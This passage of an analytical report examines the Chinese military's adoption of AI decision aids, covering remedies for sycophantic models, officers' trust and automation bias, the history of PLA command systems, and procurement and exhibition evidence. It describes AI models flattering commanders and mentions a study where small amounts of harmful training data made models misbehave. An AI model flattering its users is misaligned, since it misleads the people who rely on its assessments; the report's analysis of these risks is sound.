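Hierarchy could also help, because a general who wants disagreement can order it, for instance by requiring staff to record their own assessment before anyone asks the software. But this depends on subordinates believing that the general wants to hear what they think.

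The warning about sycophancy is also politically convenient, as are the articles on bad data, none of which, Lim found, blamed the purges. A PLA author can safely criticise a model for telling commanders what they want to hear, but takes more risk in criticising a general's staff for it. A model trained on that staff's reports might learn the same behaviour.

### Testing the proposed remedies

The June 2026 author proposed unusually specific remedies. According to AGC Communication News' *CINA. Allarmi sulla IA Sicofante in teatro di combattimento*, an Italian account, the author wanted developers to train military models not to flatter and to test whether they stick to the facts under pressure. The author also wanted the systems to present their main assumptions, counter-evidence, alternative scenarios, risks and evidence that people can verify, and wanted cross-checks between models, wargames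 against an adversary and human oversight to become standard procedure.

Counter-evidence is probably the best of these for the river staff. A line reading "no bridging equipment seen" would give the intelligence officer something to check in seconds. An ordinary explanation can be less useful, because it may only give the commander more reasons to believe a wrong answer. But software that has to list three objections every time will sometimes list three trivial ones, and a busy staff will learn to skip the list.

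Confidence levels help if they are accurate. When software gives 100 recommendations at 90 per cent confidence, about 90 should be right, and a staff can then focus on the doubtful cases. A good feint can still make a high confidence level misleading, and a single percentage doesn't show whether doubt comes from conflicting evidence or from very little evidence.

Training a model not to flatter users can also make it harder to correct. Researchers at A*STAR, Singapore's science agency, and a Singaporean university built a test called DuET-PD, in which users try to correct or mislead a model over several turns. They warn that training a model to resist persuasion can make it reject valid corrections, and report chatbots that refused to be corrected about the current year. Such a model could keep recommending the reserve's departure after a scout at the river reports that the column has stopped.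 Developers therefore have to test whether a model accepts valid corrections as well as whether it resists misleading claims.

Checking models against each other works only if they make different mistakes. If three models are each wrong 10 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong once in 1,000 cases. If they were trained on the same exercises, they could all be wrong in one case in ten. Their agreement would then make officers more confident without making the answer more likely to be right. A Chinese team could do better by having one model present the evidence that a move is a feint and another the evidence that it is a real attack, with officers comparing the two.

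Adversarial testing is the remedy most likely to catch a confidently wrong model before a battle. A red team could present the software with military columns with and without bridging equipment, false radio orders and decoy artillery, and record which combinations fool it. Some writers Bresnick read wanted standard test datasets, which would make models easier to compare. But developers would soon learn to do well on a fixed set, and an enemy won't use the standard feints. Lim found PLA Daily articles warning about this kind of "high score, low ability" result.

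Human review points, where the software must stop for a person, are the most popular remedy and perhaps the one officials most overrate. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025), an American analysis, contrasts the idea of a human safeguard with the habit of leaving one's thinking to a tool. A person who approves a recommendation without forming an independent view adds formal approval and a delay, but doesn't check the decision.

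In an earlier American study, published in 2024, Kahn and Michael Horowitz asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from people or AI. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People with a little knowledge were more prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most. The participants were members of the public, so officers might behave differently. Still, the result suggests that short training courses could lead officers who distrust AI to trust it too much.

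Longer training would have to include practice catching the software's mistakes. If the software is right in every lesson, officers learn that checking it is a waste of time. Regular use can also weaken the skills they need to check it. Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) cites research suggesting that language-model tools can undermine human thought and communication, and argues that worse human judgment is the deeper danger of the Pentagon's rush to adopt them. A PLA staff that lets software write every assessment for a year might be less able to write its own when the connection fails.

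In *From Reliability to Fit*, Pfaff (2026) argues that the US military should pay less attention to a model's reliability and more to how well people think with the software. This fits the example of the 100 decisions, in which the same software contributed to either 85 or 75 correct choices, depending on the staff, a difference that testing the model alone would not reveal. Reliability still matters because more reliable software leaves a good staff fewer errors to catch.

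### Does published caution change practice?

Bresnick, Takagi and Lim all read what Chinese authors published, and none reports a Chinese study that measured how much serving officers trust AI. Lim says the newspaper articles he studied can't show what officers privately believe. Colville's summary gives no figures for the "trust crisis", so the Joint Staff researchers may have based the claim on complaints they heard or on their own impressions.

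Researchers could measure trust without much difficulty by giving 40 officers 50 recommendations each, ten of them wrong, and counting how many wrong ones they accepted and right ones they rejected. They could then repeat the test with a general in the room who gives an opinion first. The PLA may have done this and kept the results secret, since an enemy could use them to learn when PLA commanders are easiest to fool.

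PLA authors still want more AI despite published warnings, and Takagi concludes that they know the dangers well and are betting on the technology anyway. He reports one argument that compares the problems of conventional warfare to the manure of London's 300,000 horses, which seemed an insoluble problem until cars replaced the horses. The comparison doesn't help much with trust, because cars removed the source of the manure, whereas putting more AI in a headquarters gives commanders more recommendations to trust or doubt.

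Some official caution is also aimed at other countries. On 11 March 2026 the defence ministry spokesman Jiang Bin, answering a question about American operations, warned against letting AI influence war decisions too much (Tencent News, 2026, *人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导、防止失控*). Colville describes Chinese state media coverage in January 2026 of a study in which a small amount of harmful training data made models misbehave on unrelated subjects. The reports implied that the researchers had tested only Western models, although one of the two they tested was Alibaba's Qwen. An officer who relied on that coverage might think the problem affected only foreign models.

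The June 2026 article is better evidence that PLA authors take the risk seriously, because it is about the PLA's own use of AI and recommends specific safeguards. Developers could fairly quickly add a box to the software for entering counter-evidence, but it would take much longer to build a staff in which a major uses that box to contradict a general. A newspaper article probably does little to bring that about.

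## Command systems in service before AI

An AI adviser at a PLA headquarters would have to receive reports and send orders through the PLA's existing databases and networks. The PLA spent more than 30 years introducing such systems and getting them to work together, which gives some idea of how long an AI system might take.

The PLA called the early work command automation (指挥自动化). The term meant using computers and communications to move reports and orders faster, while officers still did the thinking.

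### From one missile force to many separate systems

In 1973 Premier Zhou Enlai decided on a pilot project in the Second Artillery, the PLA's missile force, according to Kania. This was probably the easiest place to start. The Nautilus Institute's *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Systems of the People's Republic of China* explains that the CMC had commanded the missile force directly since 1967, through a short chain of one headquarters, the missile bases and their battalions. The CMC commanded the other services through regional headquarters called military regions. The pilot therefore had to connect fairly few headquarters, all in one service. An order to launch a missile is also much easier to put in a standard format than an order for infantry, artillery and aircraft to defend a river together.

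After a promising demonstration, the CMC decided in 1978 to extend automation to the whole PLA, with Deng Xiaoping's personal support. The PLA developed and began to introduce the systems during the 1980s, but China's computers and communications were still too backward for rapid progress. According to a Zhejiang Online (2016) profile of the command-systems engineer Liu Zhong, PLA artillery units still relied on slide rules and calculators at the time of the 1991 Gulf War.

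The PLA also built a national defence communications network around underground fibre-optic cables and gradually added satellite links. An undated guide from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) describes a data network that could quickly pass orders down the chain of command and information up to national and theatre leaders. But the PLA could not use it to direct several services in a complex joint operation.

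Kania blames the way the systems had developed. They worked well enough as proofs of concept, but they were fragmented and could share little information across services. At the river, an air force radar might detect helicopters behind the armoured column, but if the army's computers couldn't read the report, an officer would have to phone it to the army, where someone would type it in again.

Connecting such systems one pair at a time quickly becomes unmanageable as their number grows. For ten systems to exchange data directly with one another, engineers have to build and maintain 45 connections, but they need only ten if each system connects through a common format. In the early 2000s the CMC issued an outline and a set of regulations for command automation, as part of a new emphasis on standards.

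### The Integrated Command Platform

The Integrated Command Platform was the main result. The 61st Research Institute of the General Staff Department, then the PLA's central staff, began the programme in 2003. *Enabling Information-Based System of System Operations* (Pollpeter, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) says the platform connects the information systems of different services and units so that they can send, process and store data in a shared environment.

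Officers at several headquarters can enter information and look up what others have entered, and the platform can handle tens of thousands of items at once. If a drone crew corrects the position of the armoured column, for example, the local headquarters and the theater command should both see the change without anyone forwarding it. Pollpeter and colleagues think the platform can support joint work at any level of command and with civilian government bodies.

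Earlier projects had struggled mainly because nobody had defined what the software should do. Developers didn't know what officers needed, and officers didn't understand joint operations well enough to tell them. The institute therefore set up a Requirements Assessment Center and worked through more than 1,000 military documents before development began. Military experts proposed requirements, engineers built the software, and test units tried it. The project eventually involved 8,000 people from more than 300 military units, research organisations and companies.

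Wang Jianxin, the chief designer, also made the task smaller. His institute would build only the common core, and each service would write its own applications to run on it. The navy, for example, could have a submarine-tracking program that the army didn't need, as long as both services used the core's data standards. This helped win the services' support because they kept control over the applications their own officers would use.

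The institute reused existing software where it could, in line with Chinese advice that about 80 per cent of the software in a new programme should already be mature. It wrote its own when necessary, for example when the original network security software failed to meet the required standard. Some of its industrial partners had doubted that China could build the platform without much foreign technology.

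Distribution of the platform was unusually decentralized. Units worked with their own technical teams and with companies to build versions that suited them, whereas the PLA would normally give a weapon's design to a manufacturer, which would deliver finished copies. This probably made the software more useful to units with good engineers, but it also meant that two headquarters with the platform could have rather different systems.

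### What the first users found wrong

The known complaints come from testing and early deployment, when units had trouble merging their old databases with the platform and connecting their servers to it. Pollpeter and colleagues don't link these complaints to any named exercise. Merging is difficult partly because databases may use the same code for different things. If one service used the code 1 for an open bridge and another used it for a destroyed one, the software could combine the two lists without reporting an error, and a staff might then send its reserve to a destroyed bridge.

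Logistics units complained that their version had little automation and no specialised software. Other users found the platform poor at collecting, searching and analysing information. Units also lacked field communications equipment and backup lines, which made it hard to command on the move. This was a serious gap because PLA theory expects forward command posts to be mobile. The problem was in what the units had received rather than in the central design.

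The Shenyang Military Region was more positive, reporting results in 26 areas, including battlefield awareness, coordination between air and ground forces, and control of airspace. A count of areas doesn't show how much the platform improved any of them. Pollpeter and colleagues still concluded that the PLA appeared to have the technology for truly joint operations.

That may be right about the technology, but reports in PLA-affiliated media suggest that units still struggled with joint operations through the mid-2010s, at least five years after the institute finished its main development work (T2COM, 2026). Even with software that shows them air force reports, army officers still have to learn what to ask the air force for.

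### Data links and joint command centers

Fighter pilots often can't wait several seconds for a database to update, as a headquarters can, so aircraft, ships and missile batteries use data links, which send short messages in a fixed format directly from one machine to another. Suppose a ship's radar operator reads out the positions of 12 aircraft by radio, taking 15 seconds for each. Three minutes pass before the operator returns to the first aircraft, which at 900 kilometres an hour has moved 45 kilometres. With a data link that updates every 12 seconds, the aircraft moves three kilometres between updates.

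A joint data link uses the same format for several services, so an air force fighter could use a navy ship's report. The PLA developed such links in parallel with the Integrated Command Platform, and Kania thinks it probably modelled them on American and NATO ones. Far less is public about their performance. Some Chinese ships and aircraft may be unable to exchange data with others, especially any that are decades older than the links.

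In January 2016, the CMC and the theater commands set up joint operations command centers, which provided a permanent joint staff to use the shared software. The centers also run in peacetime, a principle the PLA calls "peace-war integration" (平战结合), so their staffs have a good chance of discovering before a war that two services use the same code for different things.

Interest in AI followed within months. In August 2016, the CMC Joint Staff Department issued a commentary on AI in command in response to remarks Xi made while visiting the CMC's new center, where the PLA could use decision-support software.

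### The Information Support Force

From December 2015, the Strategic Support Force did much of the work of running the networks between these centers. It also covered space, cyber and electronic warfare. The PLA broke it up in April 2024 and turned its Information and Communications Base into the Information Support Force, directly under the CMC. Kania expects the new force to become the center of the PLA's efforts to bring new technologies into its command networks.

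Political control was prominent from the force's launch. According to Takshashila Institution's *New Frontiers in China's Military Organisation* (2025), its political commissar, Li Wei, addressed the launch ceremony instead of its commander, Bi Yi, and promised that the force would resolutely obey the party, the CMC and Xi. The party has particular reason to want this promise from a network force, because whoever runs the network can cut off a commander or change what every headquarters sees.

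Xi inspected the force in December 2024 and called for "leapfrog development" of the PLA's network information systems. This suggests he wanted faster progress than steady upgrades would bring, though Chinese leaders often use such language.

Some of the force's equipment appeared in the Beijing parade of 3 September 2025. CGTN's *Information warfare, unmanned combat groups inspected in V-Day parade* (2025), a report from the state broadcaster, lists vehicles for cloud computing, "digital intelligence", air-ground networks and integrated information systems, and says they can quickly set up new networks to support joint operations. The cloud-computing vehicles would let the PLA move some shared computing power closer to the fighting, which is a small part of the combat cloud its theorists imagine. The parade showed that the vehicles exist, but not how many units have them or whether their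 software does anything that an ordinary server couldn't.

*Cyberspace Force Equipment at the 2025 Military Parade* (He and Lin, 2025) examines the vehicles of a sister force more closely. One type carried drones that probably relay signals between front-line units and a temporary base station. If so, the PLA now has at least some equipment for the mobile communications that early users of the Integrated Command Platform lacked. He and Lin's description of each vehicle's purpose is an informed guess based on its antennas, cooling equipment and resemblance to older models.

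They also found better evidence of a working capability. After an earthquake in Tibet in January 2025, the Cyberspace Force set up communications in the disaster area, and the Information Support Force later repaired fibre-optic lines. This was still a much easier test than a war, because an earthquake damages cables but doesn't jam the repair crews' radios.

### What AI tools would inherit

AI software needs the same data as the officers it advises. Qiu and colleagues designed their command-and-control language model as an application for a "data middle platform", a shared layer that collects data from separate sources and supplies them to different programs. The design resembles Wang Jianxin's division between a common core and separate applications. Engineers can connect a model to the shared layer once and replace it when a better one appears. Otherwise they have to connect every model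 to every database, which recreates the problem that the Integrated Command Platform was supposed to solve.

The data AI gets from existing command systems could vary a lot in quality within a single plan. At the river, planning software might have the reserve's exact position, because the vehicles report it automatically, but only yesterday's handwritten figure for their fuel. The route would look precise, but half the reserve might run out of fuel on the way. Logistics units once complained of having little automation, and if that is still true, supply is a likely weak point.

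AI could fix some of the old faults. A language model might greatly improve a platform that searches and analyses information badly, and companies already offer AI products designed to work with existing command systems. But AI can't replace a missing backup line, and an error in the data, such as a mislabelled bridge, could make its advice worse.

The PLA also brings trained staff to its use of AI. The CMC issued guidance on more realistic training in 2014 and further rules in 2016. From 2018 the PLA introduced new training outlines, which T2COM credits with helping to transform the force. Officers who have worked in joint headquarters since then should get more from the same software than staff with little joint experience, and should be better at noticing when it has confused two units or ignored another service.

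Wang's division of labour could cause a new kind of incompatibility if each service builds its own AI. The navy's model might classify a contact as a decoy while the air force's model classifies it as a destroyer from the same data. A joint command center could benefit from the disagreement if its staff had time to investigate. If each service acted on its own model, the services would lack a common plan despite sharing data.

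### How long a command system takes

The main intervals in this history differ greatly in length.

| Step | Dates | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Decision on the missile-force pilot to decision to expand | 1973–1978 | 5 |
| Decision to expand to start of the Integrated Command Platform | 1978–2003 | 25 |
| Development of the platform | 2003–2009 | 6 |
| End of development to standing joint command centers | 2009–2016 | 7 |

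The 25 years are a poor guide to AI because China had to develop much of the necessary computing and communications technology during that time. The six years are more relevant, and another project took about as long. Zhejiang Online reports that Liu Zhong's group delivered a major command-and-control system to troops in January 2016, after five years of work. If the PLA had started a language-model system for all its services in early 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared, six years of development would end in early 2029. Officers would then have to learn to use it, although they wouldn't have to wait for joint headquarters this time.

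The pace claimed for AI is much faster. The air force's strike planner was reportedly repaired in 15 days, and one news outlet described a battalion agent as deployed after a simulation trial. A small team can write or repair one application quickly, particularly if the data and network already exist. But getting every service to use it, maintain it and agree on what its outputs mean is closer to the work that took the 61st Research Institute six years.

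Other AI projects are at an earlier stage. Cui, Gao and colleagues offer Aiwu as a reference for major defence projects, which falls short of general use. Language models also go out of date faster than older command software. The paper by Qiu's group went online in March 2026, 16 months after the journal received it, and a model chosen at the start of a six-year programme would be far older by the end. The PLA would do better to standardize the data and the connections than the model.

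These dates depend on an uneven public record. Pollpeter and colleagues had too little information for a detailed history of the Integrated Command Platform and had to judge which stage of development some activities belonged to. The profile of Liu Zhong doesn't name the system that troops received. SWP warns that many key PLA documents are classified and that Chinese media reports mainly serve to communicate with the party leadership or on its behalf.

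Andrew Erickson's *China's Army in 2025* introduces a large collection of Chinese press articles on the ground forces. Most of the articles concern brigades and smaller units, and they contain essentially nothing about theater command headquarters, where a shared command system matters most.

Official descriptions of equipment can be incomplete too. Media reports listed four types of Cyberspace Force vehicle in the 2025 parade, but He and Lin counted six in the live broadcast. They call the omission deliberate misinformation, which seems too strong, since state television showed all six. Still, an analyst who relied on the written reports would have missed a third of the types.

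Public sources also describe old systems more openly than new ones. Much of what is publicly known about the failures of early command automation comes from accounts of how the Integrated Command Platform overcame them. Similarly, the most candid descriptions of today's AI tools may appear only when the PLA wants to explain why it has replaced them.

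## Procurement, exhibitions and exercises: what has been fielded

Outsiders can look for the PLA's AI tools in purchase notices, at arms shows and in reports of exercises. Each kind of source covers a different stage in a system's life, and news stories often confuse the stages. For example, ChinaTechNews' *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026) covers a report by two committees of the US House of Representatives and opens with the claim that the PLA is actively using models such as DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen. But the evidence it mentions for their use in command is procurement records in which the military sought servers able to run those models.

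A ladder of evidence with five rungs helps to keep the stages apart:

- Requested: a military buyer has described what it wants in a notice.
- Prototyped: engineers have built a working version and tested it themselves.
- Exhibited: a company has shown or advertised the system to buyers.
- Tried in an exercise: troops have used it in training, against a deadline.
- In routine service: units use it in their ordinary work, with trained operators and someone to repair it.

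Systems can skip rungs. A company can exhibit something it hasn't built, and the PLA can put software into service without ever showing it.

The step from exercise to routine service is probably the hardest. Developers can spend two weeks repairing the software before an exercise, as the team behind the air force's strike planner did. Once it is in service, officers have to get it working themselves, at any hour, with a manual. The Integrated Command Platform clearly reached routine service, and outsiders know some of its users' complaints.

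### How CSET selected its notices

The CSET study of February 2026 gives the most detailed view of the bottom rung. The researchers started with a collection of PLA procurement documents from January 2023 to December 2024, mostly purchase announcements, statements of intent to buy, requests for price quotations and open tenders. They used keywords and an OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-mini, to select more than 9,000 AI-related documents. The model also translated these into English and extracted the main details. The researchers then read a large subset and consulted the Chinese originals when they analysed requests about command, intelligence and targeting.

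The figure of 9,000 includes anything that supports the development or deployment of AI or autonomous technology. It covers virtual-reality platforms, factory robots and data collection as well as language models, so it is not a count of military AI systems. The researchers give no separate count for decision support because some notices were too vague to classify and others covered several tasks.

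The total also depends on how often the model made mistakes. If the larger collection included 100,000 notices unrelated to AI and the model wrongly accepted 2 per cent of them, that would add 2,000 notices to the total. Human reading reduces this kind of error much more in the study's individual examples than in the total.

The Chinese word for "target" (目标) can also mean any object that image-recognition software is used to find. CSET warns that some of the space requests may therefore concern surveillance or object detection rather than weapons.

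### What the buyers asked for

Several buyers wanted software that would collect news, social media and business data and use it to forecast social unrest, political tension or natural disasters. One buyer wanted to tabulate the time, place and circumstances of certain events and predict how they would develop. Another wanted several large models to work together on video, images, speech, text and code from news and government sources.

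Such forecasts are less useful than they sound because serious crises are rare. Suppose one begins in 10 weeks out of 1,000. Software that predicts 90 per cent of crises and raises a false alarm in 10 per cent of ordinary weeks will give nine correct warnings and 99 false ones. Staff could use the warnings to decide what to read next, but a leader who moved troops after each one would create crises. CSET raises a similar concern about miscalculation, and suggests that Washington may have to change how it sends signals if Chinese leaders rely on software to interpret them.

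The clearest example of procurement for planning is at least one request for software to help operational-level commanders with "programmatic planning" in response to major events. Of the published examples, this is the most similar to the course-of-action programs that Chinese engineers write about. There may be other such requests, but this is weak evidence that the PLA is buying campaign-planning software.

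The requests for coordination across domains are more specific. One buyer wanted a "collaborative tactical cloud" with fast, reliable communications to support reconnaissance and fire. Another wanted software to automatically match intelligence from several sources about the same location. A third request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 320 kilometres. These resemble parts of the combat cloud that PLA theorists describe, but buying all three would not necessarily connect them.

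In the targeting requests, most buyers wanted to find, identify and track objects, and a few wanted to assess damage after a strike. Buyers focused less on choosing which target to attack and with what. The PLA's public purchases therefore seem to lean toward helping staffs see the battlefield, a task for which engineers also have the best data.

### What small budgets and short deadlines imply

Most of the notices have fairly small budgets, and many suppliers have only three to six months to deliver. In that time, a company could connect an existing language model to a buyer's documents or demonstrate a planner on sample data. But it could not get the army, navy and air force to agree on what their data mean, which was a large part of the work on the Integrated Command Platform.

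CSET reads the budgets and deadlines as signs that the projects are experiments, and that the PLA may expect little from each one. This can still be a good way to buy technology. If 40 small projects each have a one in ten chance of producing something useful, four will succeed on average, and the chance that at least one does is over 98 per cent. But an outsider who reads the 40 notices could easily assume that every project gave the PLA a new capability.

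A short deadline can also mean that the product already exists and the buyer only wants a copy, in which case the software may be closer to service than an experiment would be. The notice might show whether the buyer wanted research or a delivery, but readers can't check because the documents are no longer online and CSET withheld references to them because they are sensitive. CSET does invite readers to ask about its sources.

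The study also leaves out classified notices, and the researchers didn't try to establish which proposals led to working systems that the PLA adopted.

From procurement records, Haver judges that the PLA and the defence industry have "likely procured" generative AI for open-source intelligence and for tracking foreign science and technology. She also thinks the PLA is likely using DeepSeek's models for intelligence, but bases this on a contractor's claim to have supplied one. She considers the extent of the PLA's adoption unclear.

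A patent is weaker evidence of fielding than a purchase, because an inventor can describe a system without having the data to train it. In December 2024 a state-owned defence research institute applied for a patent on a military language model that would learn from five kinds of intelligence, including human sources and intercepted signals. Haver treats the application as a proposal.

### Command software at the Zhuhai airshow

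China's largest arms companies, including the state electronics group CETC, show their command software at the biennial Zhuhai airshow. CETC has worked on PLA command systems for decades. In January 2018 its 28th Research Institute set up a joint laboratory with Baidu to bring AI, big data and cloud computing into command software, according to Kania.

At the airshow that November, CETC displayed an "intelligentized operations mission system" that could reportedly learn independently and sum up combat experience. The PLA has not fought a war recently, so the system would have had to draw that experience from exercises, simulations or other countries' wars. Someone would have to test it on unfamiliar battles before and after training to confirm that it learned, and an airshow display is not such a test.

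In 2024 the same institute presented a "multi-domain joint combat command and control system", which it said could process reconnaissance from different sources and assist commanders. CETC also showed Boundless 2.0 (无界2.0), which combines intelligence reports for command and control and is supposed to help a force respond to targets that soon move. Both descriptions are more modest than the 2018 one and easier to believe, since combining reports is an established technique. But it is unclear from either description how much the software proposes and how much it only displays, and both functions could be marketed as intelligent assistance.

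Norinco, the state company best known for tanks and artillery, displayed an Intelligent Precision Strike System. Kania places it at the 2024 show but cites an article from 2018. Defense One's *New products show China's quest to automate battle* describes a display at the 2024 show, where the system was one of ten new Norinco combat systems, so Kania's date is right for at least that display.

According to Defense One, the system also directed drones in a recent PLA exercise. It sent them out, used their data to model the battlefield, tracked targets, drew up strike plans, passed firing information to the weapons and organised follow-up strikes. This would put it on the fourth rung, but the article doesn't identify the exercise or the unit, or give the number of targets the system found or missed.

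Norinco made the boldest claim in a video at its booth, which presented almost everything except the order to fire as autonomous. An officer would remain in the loop, though perhaps only to authorize firing. The video was advertising, so the drones may have needed more human help than it showed.

### Starsee and Utenet

Smaller companies also offer decision-support products. Starsee (摄星智能) advertises platforms that gather open-source intelligence and software that matches weapons to targets. Kania cites promotional material from 2021, which does not show who bought the products.

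Far more is public about Utenet (渊亭科技). The English names U-Tenet and DataExa almost certainly refer to the same company, because the accounts share the distinctive Chinese name and a product called Tianji. *An Analysis of China's First Military LLM*, an article in the newsletter China: Technosphere, gives the full name as 厦门渊亭信息科技有限公司 and says Hong Wanfu founded the firm in Xiamen in 2014. Its other customers include China's central bank and China Mobile.

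The company launched Tianji in 2023 as a military language model that answers questions, plans missions, allocates forces, improves operations and compiles intelligence. Buyers can choose versions with 7 billion to more than 130 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts during training. A version with 130 billion apparently needs six Huawei chips with 64 gigabytes of memory each. This is plausible because the model takes up 260 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and six chips provide 384. A headquarters could therefore run it on its own equipment, without a commercial cloud.

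Defense One describes two companion products, one that stores and combines intelligence and another that displays the battlefield. It also cites a Chinese consulting firm's report that the company has more than a million high-quality documents and over 300 terabytes of military imagery. The collection could be valuable, but its size doesn't show how much of it concerns commanders' decisions.

The newsletter China: Technosphere reports that PLA units already use Tianji. It says a theater command uses it to plan ammunition transport, a defence academy to plan attacks on fleeting targets, and a command academy to answer questions such as how a certain tank performs at high altitude. The newsletter appears to take these examples from the company's own material, and it doesn't name the theater command or give dates.

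Ammunition transport is the most plausible use of AI. A planner can check whether the trucks arrived, mistakes are usually recoverable, and the job doesn't require judging the enemy's intentions. PLA logistics units had complained that the Integrated Command Platform gave them little automation, so they also had a reason to want help.

The newsletter claims that a joint operations command center used Tianji to cut the whole chain, from threat assessment through target allocation to damage assessment, to eight seconds. Eight seconds is hardly enough for a real strike at any distance, since a missile flying at 900 metres a second would cover only 7.2 kilometres and a drone would then have to inspect the damage. The figure probably measures computing time, perhaps in a simulation. It leaves out the time officers would need to read the result and agree with it.

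The company lists 16 PLA bodies as customers, including the army, the navy and the CMC's Joint Staff Department. The list still includes the Strategic Support Force, which the PLA dissolved in April 2024, so at least part of it is out of date. A listed body could have bought a theater-wide planning system, or one of its offices could have bought a small database years ago.

A procurement document found by the newsletter China: Technosphere is firmer evidence. It shows the company supplying a training platform based on a large model to a customer in Changsha, which the newsletter thinks may be the National University of Defense Technology. If so, the university bought a tool for organising and teaching knowledge, not for directing troops. In March 2026 the company launched MilClaw, a military version of OpenClaw, a program that carries out computer tasks by itself. The newsletter gives no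 evidence that MilClaw has gone beyond being exhibited.

### Exercise reports and foreign assessments

The air force strike planner, the subject of the August 2026 documentary, is the decision aid whose use in an exercise is best documented. The evidence that troops have used War Skull or the NUDT battalion agent is much weaker.

The Pentagon's annual report, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), says in its summary that China continues to accelerate its development of military technology, including AI. California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China's Military* quotes a passage saying that China kept investing during 2024 in AI for uses including "decision-making assistance". The same article says Pentagon analysts think China is still developing the concepts and capabilities it would need for intelligentized warfare.

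The Pentagon's terms "developing" and "investing" describe stages before fielding. The Pentagon can draw on secret intelligence and has no obvious reason to understate Chinese progress, so its caution deserves some weight. But it may also leave a system out of a public report to avoid revealing how it learned about it, and the passage on investment covers 2024. DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China's military notes Beijing's progress on LLMs* (2025) highlights the Pentagon's finding that China has been catching up with the United States in generative AI. That progress makes better military software possible, but the finding concerns the country's technology and doesn't show what PLA headquarters use.

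The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which Congress created to study the security effects of trade with China, published its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) on 18 November. According to the Syrian state news agency SANA (2026), the report found that PLA training in 2026 had included AI for recognising targets and allocating fire, as well as decision-support systems for command.

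If SANA's summary is accurate, a US government body now puts some command aids on the fourth rung. But the summary gives no unit, exercise or result, and "decision support" could mean anything from a program that schedules trucks to one that recommends a plan of attack. The commission also relied on Chinese procurement documents that CSET had analysed for a separate point about Nvidia chips, so its report and CSET's work are not fully independent.

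The table gives the highest rung that the evidence supports reasonably well, along with any stronger claim.

| System | Supported rung | Stronger claim |
|---|---|---|
| Event predictors, planning aid and tactical cloud in the CSET notices | Requested | None |
| Servers to run DeepSeek and Qwen for a command system | Requested | None specific to command |
| NUDT battalion agent | Prototyped | Some news outlets call it deployed |
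| War Skull | Prototyped | Use in Joint Sword-2024, from an opinion column |
| CETC's 2018 mission system | Exhibited | It learns independently |
| CETC's 2024 multi-domain system and Boundless 2.0 | Exhibited | None about use by troops |
| Starsee's weapon-matching software | Exhibited (advertised) | None about use by troops |
| Norinco's strike system | Exhibited | Use in an unnamed exercise, in Defense One |
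| Utenet's Tianji | Exhibited (advertised) | Use by a theater command and a joint command center |
| Air force strike planner | Tried in an exercise | None |
| Integrated Command Platform, which predates the AI tools | In routine service | None |

Norinco's system could reasonably be ranked one level higher, since Defense One reports its use in the exercise as fact. Tianji is harder to rank because good evidence supports the purchase of one related product but not the most important claims about its use.

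### Secrecy or experiments?

Kania thinks that Chinese development and experimentation almost certainly go further than the public displays. This is very likely true, since no military shows everything it is working on, but the PLA could have many secret prototypes without having any in routine service.

The PLA's public procurement notices could look small and experimental even if it were also buying large systems in secret. CSET thinks the PLA publishes such detailed requests partly to reach commercial companies outside the traditional defence industry. It doesn't need a public notice to reach an established defence contractor such as CETC, and a large order for theater command software would probably be classified.

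Secrecy can hide failures just as easily. If a theater command tried a planning model for six months and went back to paper, the PLA would have little reason to announce it. The public record would still contain the procurement request and perhaps the maker's advertisement, so the software would look more successful than it was.

Wide use should also be harder to hide than a trial. Suppose each headquarters with a decision aid has a 2 per cent chance each year of appearing in a public report that identifies the software. If five headquarters have it, the chance of at least one report that year is about 10 per cent. If 200 have it, the chance is 98 per cent. A year without reports would therefore be fairly strong evidence that the software isn't in 200 headquarters, but only weak evidence that it isn't in five. The calculation assumes that censors don't remove every mention, which they might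 do for a command system.

Analysts could look for routine signs that an AI planner is in use, such as a repair contract, a course for its operators or a complaint that an update had broken it. An order for 30 more copies would also suggest that the buyer had found some use for the first. PLA media have acknowledged problems with new tanks, so they might well report similar problems with planning software.

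Secrecy probably hides small, local uses of AI better than large ones. An intelligence office can use a language model to summarise foreign news, and a depot can use AI to plan truck routes, without changing who commands or training many people. Both could already be routine without outsiders knowing. Software that proposed campaign plans in all five theater commands would require shared data, new staff procedures and thousands of trained officers, so it would be much harder to hide.
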